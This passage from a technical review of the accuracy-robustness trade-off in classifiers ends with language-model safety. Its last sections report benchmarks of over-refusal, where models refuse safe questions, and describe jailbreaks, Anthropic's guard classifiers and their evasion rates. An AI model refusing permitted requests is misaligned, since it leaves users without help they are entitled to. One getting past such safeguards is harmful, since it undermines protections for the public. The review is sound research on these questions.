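A Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all the classifier's scores by ten makes it ten times steeper without changing any answer. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite collection of classifiers, with p now standing for the logarithm of their number. They prove that any classifier in the collection that fits noisy labels too well has an average distance of at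 most order √(p/(nd)), as long as this is not extremely small. A large average distance again requires p to be near nd. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had boundaries farther from the images and did better on test images.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to performance on new data. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, r the network's average squared error on the training examples, L its Lipschitz constant and ρ the attacker's ℓ2 budget. They prove that the error under attack is higher on new examples than on training examples by at least

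σ² − (√r + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, r = 0.09 and Lρ = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.09, so a smooth network that fits noise will look more robust on its training examples than it is. For networks with unlimited parameters, the limit on L in the main result still grows like n^(1/d).

Size alone doesn't bring robustness, however. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that one simple type of model stays fragile however many parameters it has, while another becomes robust once p reaches about nd. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified transformer on artificial images in which one patch carries the class signal and the others contain noise. If the signal is strong enough and the attacker's budget is well below the signal's strength, adversarial training fits the training images almost perfectly,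 and both clean and robust error on new images are close to zero.

### Scaling up on CIFAR-10

By 2024, researchers were training robust networks on hundreds of millions of artificial images from generative models, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images of its own. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measured what this achieves. The researchers trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images, and fitted the test loss with a formula that, for perfect artificial images, has the form

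loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images.

Their best network trained on 500 million images and reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The 2019 defence with extra unlabelled images reached 89.7% and 59.5%. In five years, clean accuracy rose by 4 points and robust accuracy by 14. Part of the gain came from using computation more efficiently. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training computation.

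The formula also implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the best network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time.

People also score about 90% by this study's estimate. The three human members of the panel described earlier classified only the attacked images that the best network got wrong. If they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy is 90.5%. Excluding the invalid images, in which the attack had hidden or changed the object, their accuracy is 96.5% and the network's is 79.5%. The gap is about 17 points with or without the invalid images. These human scores are generous estimates, because the three people might have misclassified some of the other images,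 and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the gap. They started from random noise and followed the gradient to images that a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 20. A set of images that fills nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

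Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower. This correlation doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks were far from the figure for photographs. More data doesn't automatically lower the dimension. CLIP has a huge training set, but its "cat" images still varied in about 2,650 dimensions at the same resolution.

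### Thirty-six models without adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 results concern small images and one kind of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on ImageNet. The models had been trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The study used six types of attack that need no access to the model's inner workings: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask over the image, added objects, common corruptions such as noise and fog, and artistic renditions of the object. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong after it.

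The success rate was about 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. But larger models are usually trained on more data as well. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the rate was only 0.5 points lower with ten times the data and 12.5 points lower with ten times the parameters.

The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate at 10.3%, while the fitted line gives about 20% for a model of its size. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher success rates than the DINOv2 model.

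Six people also classified images under the strongest mask, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of opacity. At the highest level, the best of the five models compared was about 87% accurate. Each person saw only 25 images per level, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain.

These results are good evidence that larger models cope better with changes nobody has tailored to them. They don't show how the models would perform under gradient-based attacks, which reduce ordinary networks' accuracy to near 0%. Because the fitted lines have no term like E, they also can't show whether the improvement would eventually stop.

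### A shortage or a floor?

The CIFAR-10 record is hard to reconcile with a fixed total of clean and robust accuracy, because both rose together for years. The strongest case for a limit is the predicted plateau in robust accuracy near 90%, but people score about the same on attacked images, mainly because some attacks hide or change the object. The limit comes from the threat model, which allows such attacks, and a perturbation budget that never changed what people see would remove most of it.

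The 17-point gap between networks and people seems to reflect a shortage of data and computation more than a waterbed effect. Networks can already fit their training images robustly, as Prach and Lampert's 93% shows, and more data narrows the difference between training and new images. Closing the gap could still be impractical if it takes 10³⁰ operations, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements and applies to one family of networks and one training method. The No Free Robustness theorem doesn't establish that the gap is permanent either, because it relies on a secret table with no pattern to learn. People recognize attacked images without having seen 10³¹ photographs, so real images must have patterns that a better method could use.

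With fixed resources, the trade-off remains. Prach and Lampert trained one network design on CIFAR-10, changing only one setting in the loss, and no value they tried did well on both clean accuracy and guaranteed robustness. One value gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no guaranteed robustness, while another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy.

It is less clear whether unlimited data would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. The best robust network of 2024 had a clean accuracy about 6 points below that of the best ordinary networks, which are close to 100% on CIFAR-10. The scaling study can't show whether more data would close this gap, because its formula describes a loss that combines clean and robust performance. Fitting clean and robust performance separately, for ordinary and robust networks trained on the same images, would show whether the gap shrinks to zero.

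## The search for a conservation law

Bode's law is an equation in which the logarithms of the sensitivity across frequencies add up to a total that the plant sets, whatever controller a designer chooses. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for image classifiers, but several results resemble one. For each, we can ask whether it is an equation or only a bound, what stays fixed, and whether a network can put the excess sensitivity somewhere harmless.

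### Slopes along a path

Suppose a network gives one image a score of −1, meaning "dog", and another a score of +1, meaning "cat". Along any path between the two images, the slopes of the score add up to 2. For a score f and a path x(t) from image a to image b,

∫ ∇f(x(t)) · x′(t) dt = f(b) − f(a).

This equation holds for any network with a smooth score, and it forces a waterbed effect, because flattening the score on one stretch of the path makes it steeper on another. If the images are 10 apart and the score rises evenly by 2 between them, the slope is 0.2 all the way. If the score is flat within 4 of each image, it has to rise by 2 over the remaining distance of 2, so the slope there must average 1.

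The steeper network is better if no images lie in the middle. An attacker who moves either image by up to 4 can't change the network's score, and the steep stretch does no harm. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10 are large enough to allow this. Even between the closest training images from different classes, protecting both against the usual attack budget takes up less than a third of the distance, and a network can be arbitrarily steep in the rest.

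The total also depends on how we measure it. The slopes add up to 2 in both versions of the example, but the squared slopes add up to 0.4 in the even version and 2 in the other. Bode's law uses logarithms, but the logarithms of the slopes have no finite total if part of the path is flat.

### Contours and frequencies

The coarea formula extends the argument from a path to a whole region. On a map, steep ground has crowded contour lines, and the total steepness of the ground equals the total length of its contours. For a score f,

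∫ ‖∇f‖ dx = ∫ (area of the surface where f = t) dt.

If the score rises from −1 at the left edge of a 10-by-10 map to +1 at the right edge, and the contours are straight, each contour is 10 units long. The total steepness is this length multiplied by the 2-unit rise in score, which gives 20 wherever on the map the rise takes place. If the contours wind and are each 15 units long, the total is 30. The total therefore has a minimum but no fixed value, and it is higher for a network with a more intricate boundary.

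The formula counts every point on the map equally, including points that no real image occupies. If we weight each point by how often images occur there, the total becomes the amount of data that the contours pass through. A network can bring this total close to zero by running all its contours through empty regions.

A linear classifier can't do that, because its slope is the same everywhere. Its score is w·x + b, and Parseval's identity divides the weights w among the striped patterns that make up an image:

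‖w‖₂² = the sum, over all patterns U of unit length, of (w·U)².

Each term is the squared sensitivity to one pattern. If ‖w‖₂ stayed fixed, lowering the sensitivity at one frequency would raise it at another. But nothing fixes ‖w‖₂, so a designer can set the weight on an uninformative pattern to zero without raising any other weight.

A real conflict appears once we fix the gap between the classes' scores. Suppose that two classes differ by 1 in a coarse pattern and by 1 in a fine one, and that the boundary lies halfway between them. With equal weights, it takes a change of 1 in either pattern to cross the boundary. Shifting weight from the fine pattern to the coarse one might raise the distance along the fine pattern to 2, but the distance along the coarse pattern then falls to 0.67. As long as neither weight is negative, the two distances obey

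1/(coarse distance) + 1/(fine distance) = 2.

This is a small conservation law, and a curved boundary breaks it. With the coarse pattern on the horizontal axis and the fine pattern on the vertical axis, the classes are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A boundary could run level at a height of 0.9 until it is directly above the first class, slope down to a height of 0.1 directly below the second, and stay level after that. No purely horizontal change could then move either class across the boundary, and a purely vertical change would have to be at least 0.9. The sum of the reciprocals would fall from 2 to about 1.1.

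*TaFD* proves a similar conflict between robustness to pixel noise and robustness to changes of colour. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gradient that is best against noise has some component in the directions that alter colour, so no network is best against both. The theorem doesn't show that any total is conserved.

### Networks with a conserved total

Symplectic networks satisfy an exact conservation law by design. Their structure is taken from mechanics, where each position is paired with a momentum. Let D be the matrix that describes how small changes to the input change the output, and let Ω be a fixed matrix that encodes the pairing. A symplectic network satisfies DᵀΩD = Ω for every setting of its weights. Taking determinants gives (det D)² = 1, so the network preserves volume at every input, as *Symplectic Generative Networks (SGNs)* (2025) points out.

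The singular values of D are the factors by which the network stretches small changes in independent directions. Their product is the size of det D, which is 1 here, so their logarithms add up to zero, as the logarithms of the sensitivity do in the simplest form of Bode's law. *LLN* (2026), which uses symplectic layers to predict how physical systems evolve, derives the stricter rule that the singular values come in reciprocal pairs. If the layers shrink changes in one direction to a tenth, they must enlarge changes in another tenfold.

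The law covers only the symplectic layers. The network in *LLN* has one ordinary layer before them and one after, and the paper notes that the complete predictor doesn't have to preserve volume. A classifier could also end in an ordinary layer. If that layer's output didn't depend on the direction that the earlier layers had enlarged tenfold, the enlargement wouldn't affect the classifier's answers.

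### Data that fill the gap

All of these escapes depend on unused space, either between the classes or in directions that the network ignores. A Poincaré inequality measures how much space the data leave between them:

Var f(X) ≤ C × E‖∇f(X)‖².

Here X is a random input, the left-hand side is the variance of the score, and the right-hand side is C times the average squared slope, where C depends only on the data. If a classifier gives half of the inputs a score near −1 and the other half a score near +1, the variance is about 1, so the average squared slope must be at least about 1/C. The average covers only inputs that occur, so a classifier cannot meet this bound by being steep only where no inputs occur.

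When the features are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, C is 1 in any number of dimensions. With 3,072 features, two random inputs are typically about 78 apart. An even rise from −1 to +1 over that distance would have a slope of only 0.026, but the inequality requires a root-mean-square slope of about 1, which is nearly 40 times as steep.

Parseval's identity turns this into a statement about frequencies. For any smooth network on such data, the sum over all frequencies of the squared sensitivities, averaged over inputs, is at least the variance of the score. For a linear score, the sum equals the variance. Fixing the variance of a linear score therefore fixes this sum, which Parseval's identity alone does not do.

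Photographs vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones, which weakens the law. Suppose a coarse pattern has a variance of 100 and a fine one has a variance of 0.01. For a linear score to have a variance of 1, it needs a sensitivity of 0.1 if it uses only the coarse pattern, or 10 if it uses only the fine one. Switching from the fine pattern to the coarse one therefore reduces the total squared sensitivity from 100 to 0.01. This lowers accuracy only if the coarse pattern predicts the class less well.

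Gaps between the classes loosen the inequality much further. Suppose the inputs form two bell-shaped clusters with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 10 apart, and the score is the one from the first example, which is flat within 4 of each centre. Only about 3 inputs in 100,000 fall on the steep stretch, so the average squared slope is about 0.00003, while the variance is close to 1. C must therefore be above 30,000. If the gap were completely empty, no finite C would work. The inequality significantly constrains a classifier only when the classes meet or overlap.

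### Bahmani's bound

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, builds a similar constant into a bound on clean and robust error. The starting point is simple. If an input lies within ε of the decision boundary, an attacker can change the classifier's answer, and the old and new answers can't both be right. Therefore

clean error + robust error ≥ the share of inputs within ε of the boundary.

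Like the identity behind TRADES, this doesn't by itself imply a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The robust error alone must be at least that large, because the attacker can leave an input unchanged if the classifier already gets it wrong.

A second bound covers noisy labels. The two errors must add up to at least the probability that two independent labels for the same input disagree. If a tenth of the labels in a two-class task are flipped at random, that probability is 18%.

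To get a bound that no choice of classifier can avoid, Bahmani defines a constant C(ε). It is the largest ratio, over all functions in a chosen family, between how much the function varies across inputs and how much an attacker can change its value. For a number Y that the function has to predict, with half the squared error as the loss, the proof gives

C(ε) × (loss under attack) + (C(ε) + 1) × (clean loss) ≥ Var(Y)/6.

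The printed theorem leaves out the first C(ε), but the proof produces it. If C(ε) is small, every function that varies enough to predict Y is also easy to disturb, so at least one of the two losses must be substantial.

For linear predictors on independent features with a standard deviation of 1, C(ε) is 3/ε² under ℓ2 attacks. When the budget and the variance of Y are both 1, the right-hand side is 0.17. Even when Y is an exact linear function of the features, no linear predictor can bring the left-hand side below about 1.46, nearly nine times as much. The bound is therefore true but too loose to locate the trade-off. It is even looser for the two clusters above, where C(1) is over 2,000 for any family that includes the score with the flat ends, so both losses could be below 0.0001 without violating the bound.

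Bahmani also derives when linear regression must give up accuracy. With independent features and ℓ2 attacks, this happens once ε is much larger than σ/‖θ‖, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and θ is the vector of true coefficients. Up to constant factors, this threshold matches the exact curves that Javanmard and colleagues calculated.

### An uncertainty principle for networks

In quantum mechanics, the more precisely a particle's position is determined, the less precisely its momentum can be. In *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that the same mathematics makes the conflict between accuracy and robustness unavoidable.

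They take the network's loss for one label, as a function of the image, and rescale it to a function ψ whose square integrates to 1. They then treat ψ² like a probability density over all possible images. For one pixel x, let σx be the standard deviation of x under this density, and let σp² be the integral of the squared slope of ψ along x. Then

σp σx ≥ 1/2.

In the proof, integration by parts gives 1 = ∫ψ² = −2∫(x − m)ψψ′, where m is the mean of x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most 2σxσp.

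The inequality holds if the loss falls to zero far from the images, but a classifier's loss usually doesn't. For example, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a constant loss has a σx of 0.29 but no slope, so σp and the product are both zero. Zhang and colleagues address this by excluding inputs where the loss exceeds some large constant. The loss then drops abruptly at the edge of the remaining region, and that artificial drop can dominate σp.

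A bigger problem is the step from the inequality to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small σx keeps the loss functions for "car" and "deer" apart, which makes the classifier accurate, and that the resulting large σp makes it easy to attack. But suppose we swap the two answers of a perfect classifier of cars and deer. This exchanges the loss functions for the two classes, so σx and σp keep the same values, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. These values therefore can't determine how accurate a classifier is.

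Their experiments give mixed results. They trained ordinary networks for up to 50 passes through the data and attacked them with four gradient steps, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data and network | Clean, 1 pass | Clean, 50 passes | Robust, 1 pass | Robust, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet | 98.65 | 99.57 | 90.88 | 98.27 |
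| MNIST, ConvNet | 97.31 | 98.72 | 41.44 | 53.74 |
| MNIST, YGCNN | 97.35 | 99.19 | 59.84 | 45.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.42 | 86.86 | 10.67 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 45.71 | 63.07 | 12.49 | 2.88 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 67.71 | 86.61 | 10.64 | 0.08 |

Two of the three MNIST networks improved on both measures. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet also improved on both between the first and fifth passes, before its robust accuracy collapsed. Zhang and colleagues explain these exceptions by saying that the networks had not yet reached the lower bound, while YGCNN roughly had. But they infer this from the accuracies instead of measuring σx and σp, so the explanation would fit any result. The product σxσp equals its lower bound of 1/2 only when ψ is a single bell curve, and no useful classifier has a loss of that shape.

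The ResNet is a weaker counterexample than it appears. Its robust accuracy of 98.27% is higher than the 95.7% that TRADES reached with adversarial training at the same budget, which is implausible for an undefended network. The four-step attack probably missed many weaknesses, so the whole table is poor evidence for or against a conservation law.

In a supplementary experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to combine accuracy and robustness directly. They changed images in the direction opposite to an attack, which makes them easier to classify, and trained a second network to make the same changes. The second network failed to reproduce the high-frequency parts of these changes, and they take this failure as further support for the principle. A simpler explanation is that the direction of each change depends on the image's correct label, so a network would already have to identify the label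 to reproduce the change.

### The 2026 version

Three of the same researchers returned to the idea with others. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, again weight inputs by their squared loss, so hard inputs count most. They project each input onto one direction and compare its position with the slope of the loss there. If position and slope are correlated, the hard inputs form a tilted band when plotted against each other. The new inequality is

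(smallest thickness of the band) × (spread of the sensitivity) ≥ 1/2.

They call the combinations below 1/2 a forbidden region. They argue that if training squeezes the hard inputs into a thin band near the decision boundary, the loss there must become more sensitive to small changes.

The new version improves on the old one by including the loss gradient itself in the inequality, but the result now depends on the units of the loss. Measuring the loss in bits instead of natural units multiplies every gradient by 1.44, which changes the spread of the sensitivity without changing any of the network's answers. The gradient also enters through its variation between inputs rather than its size, so if the loss were equally steep at every input, this term would add nothing. Limits on these quantities don't translate into limits on the possible combinations of clean and robust accuracy.

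The paper reports that hiding the input components with the strongest link between value and gradient during training improves robustness without adversarial training. The method may be useful, but it doesn't test the inequality, which holds with or without the method.

### Adding pixels to see where the steepness goes

*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, from some of the same researchers, looks for the excess sensitivity in a trained network. The method spaces out the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image and fills the gaps with a constant value. The main experiment adds 24 constant pixels for each original one. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in per cent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for the attacks.

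| Network | Clean | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 90.47 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Expanded images | 95.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Expanded images, constant pixels reset after the attack | 95.63 | 88.11 | 86.25 |

The researchers conclude that the network gained accuracy by becoming very sensitive to the added pixels, which the attacks then exploited. Resetting those pixels to their training value removes most of the effect.

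The experiment doesn't show that raising accuracy reduced robustness, since the original network had almost no robustness to lose. The attacker could also change 25 times as many numbers in the expanded images. And 88.11% isn't a robust accuracy, because the attack didn't account for the reset. An attacker who knew about it would change only the original pixels. The paper acknowledges that it offers a diagnosis, not a defence.

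Its other results also count against a forced exchange. When the expansion left only three constant pixels for each original one, clean accuracy still rose to 95.13%, but resetting the constant pixels restored robust accuracy to only 0.01%. The network thus gained nearly as much accuracy even though its weakness was not confined to the added pixels. The researchers attribute the failed recovery to how the spacing lines up with the steps of the network's first layer.

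If steepness collected in the added pixels, it could be harmless, because a system that added them itself after receiving the image would give an attacker no access to them. Attacking only the original pixels would show whether any robustness remained.

### No-free-lunch theorems

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) proves that an attacker can fool any imperfect classifier if the inputs in a class are sufficiently concentrated. The condition, a Talagrand inequality, implies that nearly all of the class lies close to any set that contains even a small share of it. The inputs that the classifier gets wrong form such a set, so a small change to most other inputs can make the classifier get them wrong too. The condition holds for bell curves and for points spread evenly over a sphere, among others.

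Let σ be the noise level of the class and "err" the classifier's clean error on it. The critical size of an attack is

ε* = σ √(2 ln(1/err)),

and for any larger budget ε, robust accuracy on the class is at most exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)). The table applies the formula with σ = 1.

| Clean error (%) | Critical size | Highest possible robust accuracy at ε = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
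| 0.01 | 4.3 | 78 |

With 3,072 independent features, a typical input has a length of about 55, so a change of 5 is fairly small. But the limit loosens as the clean error falls, and it disappears for a perfect classifier. Under this theorem, greater accuracy allows more robustness, which is the opposite of a waterbed effect.

The limit is also weak for photographs, because σ must be at least as large as the standard deviation in any direction. Suppose the average brightness of the cat photographs in CIFAR-10 varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening a photograph changes all 3,072 numbers together, so σ is at least 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. For a classifier with a 1% error, the critical size is then at least 17, while the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

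Dohmatob also gives a version for ℓ∞ attacks, in which the critical size is divided by the square root of the number of features. That version can't hold for every classifier. Suppose that a class has 3,072 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and that a classifier errs only when the first feature is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The claimed critical size is then 0.055, but changing every feature by twice that amount raises the error only to 1.3%.

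*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) studies how many examples a learner needs to get close to the best predictor in a chosen family, whatever the distribution of the data. Apart from constant factors, the number is the same with and without an attacker, for any set of permitted changes. This is consistent with Prach and Lampert's tasks, on which robust learning needs vastly more examples, because their secret tables form a family so large that learning it is hard even without an attacker, and clean accuracy comes easily only because of one extra feature. The 2026 theorem limits the number of examples needed, but it doesn't guarantee that the best robust predictor in a family will also have high clean accuracy.

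### An equation linking accuracy and stability

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, offers an equation instead of a bound. Let A be clean accuracy, S the share of inputs whose answer stays the same after a given change, and R the accuracy after the change. Then

R = A(2S − 1) + (1 − S).

With two classes, an answer is right after the change if it was right before and stayed the same, or if it was wrong and flipped. Each extra point of clean accuracy adds 0.8 points to R when S is 0.9, but lowers R by 0.4 points when S is 0.3. Liu concludes that a trade-off appears only if the change alters more than half of the answers.

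In addition to the theorem's conditions of balanced classes and balanced answers, the equation requires right and wrong answers to be equally likely to flip. If A and S are both 0.9, the formula gives an R of 0.82. But R is 0.8 if only right answers flip, which is what an attacker aims for, and 1 if only wrong ones do. Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%, for which the formula gives an R of at least 7.8%, but its accuracy under attack was zero.

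Even where the equation holds, S can change. Robust training is meant to raise S, and if S rises, R rises too as long as the classifier is right more than half the time.

Liu uses the same framework to define "incompatible noise" as two kinds of noise for which higher accuracy under one means lower accuracy under the other. The example is a classifier of quantum bits, where one kind of noise randomizes the bit with some probability and the other swaps its two states. The two are incompatible only if the swap happens more than half the time. A classifier that reversed its answers would then be accurate under the swaps but fail under the randomizing noise. This is a real waterbed effect, but it requires noise that usually turns the input into its opposite.

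The framework also provides a new interpretation of the original no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that any model that does well on one distribution of data does badly on some other. Applying a change to every input produces a new distribution, and R is the model's accuracy on it. If the change flips every answer in a two-class task, accuracy on the new distribution is 100% minus accuracy on the old one, so any gain on the old distribution is an equal loss on the new one. This loss has no practical effect if the new data never occur, as with photographs from a world where cats look like dogs.

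### Comparing the candidates with Bode's law

Two other lines of work draw on control theory or information theory, but neither produces a conserved total. Terzi and colleagues, who describe the loss of accuracy as a waterbed effect, argue that adversarial training reduces the information a network keeps about its input. This lowers accuracy on the original task, but besides making the network more robust, it helps when the network is adapted to sufficiently different tasks. *Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (2020) derives lower limits on the error of any prediction algorithm, for data with any distribution. Like the limits that Fang and Zhu proved for learned controllers, these apply to the error as a whole and don't imply that reducing it in one place raises it in another.

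The table compares the main candidates.

| Candidate | Equation or bound | What stays fixed | Where the excess can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes along a path | Equation | The difference between two scores | Between the classes |
| Parseval's identity for a linear score | Equation | Nothing, unless the designer fixes the total weight | Nowhere harmless, but the total can shrink |
| Symplectic layers | Equation | The sum of the logarithms of the stretching factors | Directions that the last layer ignores |
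| Poincaré inequality | Bound | The constant C | Gaps in the data |
| Uncertainty principle | Bound | The minimum product of 1/2 | Images that never occur |
| Dohmatob's theorem | Bound | The noise level of the class | No excess to place; the limit loosens as clean error falls |

Bode's law requires a complete description of the system's response, a total that the designer can't lower, and limited bandwidth for the excess. Of the cases above, only linear scores with a fixed variance, on bell-curve data that vary equally in every direction, have counterparts to all three. The weights describe the whole response, the variance fixes the total, and the data leave no unused direction to absorb the excess. Modern classifiers of photographs fall outside this case because they aren't linear and photographs don't vary equally in every direction.

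For real images, the most useful unknown is therefore the constant C. Any trained network gives a lower limit on C, because C must be at least the variance of the network's score divided by its average squared slope. A smooth network that separates the classes well would show that C is large and the Poincaré bound is weak. Proving that a trade-off is unavoidable would require an upper limit on C, which trained networks can't provide, however many are tested.

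## The same question for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is the nearest equivalent of an image classifier's loss of clean accuracy.

Text has no natural counterpart to a perturbation budget. Someone who wants a harmful answer can word the request in any way that still gets a useful reply. A jailbreak is a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful questions in a given subject. Researchers therefore measure robustness by how often a collection of jailbreaks succeeds, or by how much work it takes to find a new one.

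Any one model faces some trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suppose a model scores each request for how harmful it looks and refuses those above a threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 1, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises these figures to 98% and 50%. But if a better model has averages of 0 and 4 with the same spread, a threshold of 2 refuses 98% of harmful requests and only 2% of harmless ones. A waterbed effect would require something that prevents this kind of improvement.

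### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or what armed robbery is. It also has 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, to catch models that answer everything. The table gives the percentage of safe questions that each model refused. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

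| Model | Refused fully | Refused partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Mistral 7B without a system prompt answered even the most unsafe questions. Adding the safety prompt made it answer fewer of them but also refuse more safe ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the 200 unsafe questions, yet it refused fewer safe ones than Mistral 7B did with the safety prompt. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to models reacting too strongly to particular words. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions about actions like building a weapon in a video game, often after recognizing that the setting was a game. Such errors are avoidable because the question itself contains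 enough information to show that it is safe.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) built a much larger test automatically. One language model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each as five prompts meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused. A separate set has 600 harmful prompts.

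Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts tended to refuse more of the hard harmless prompts. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly. Across successive versions of GPT-3.5, for example, refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

This correlation is weaker evidence of a forced trade-off than it looks. Developers who choose a cautious setting will get more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, as with the threshold above. How the researchers selected the hard set may also inflate the correlation. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that pass the vote may still be harmful. That would be up to about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard set, so some refusals of "harmless" prompts may be correct.

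Some models also don't fit the pattern. One version of GPT-4 refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, the same share as the last GPT-3.5, although the GPT-4 models were much better at refusing harmful prompts. The tradeoff also varied between models. A system prompt asking for safe and helpful answers made GPT-3.5 refuse about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. For Mistral's large model, the increases were about 20% and 10%.

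### Classifiers that guard a model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier that blocks harmful exchanges. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained such classifiers at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote a list of rules, the "constitution", describing permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the answer as it is generated and can stop the output partway.

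*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its work on preventing jailbreaks, describes a first prototype that withstood over 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a public test, 339 people tried to break the system, and one team found a universal jailbreak.

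Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then made three changes:

1. A single classifier reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own.
2. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one.
3. A probe replaces the cheap classifier. It is a simple linear formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run.

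The table shows the effect of each change. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Live queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
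| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The final system is better than the old design in every column. Its refusal rate was 0.05% in a month-long trial on live traffic. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% as much compute as the model it guards, so the drop in refusals didn't come with an increase in compute.

Testers found one serious jailbreak in the final system, but the counts are too small to show that it is safer than the two systems before it. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. This is moderate evidence of an improvement, although the models they guarded and some of the test questions also changed.

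Evading the old classifiers also left attackers with less accurate answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to hard science questions, the guarded model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

### Who bears the cost

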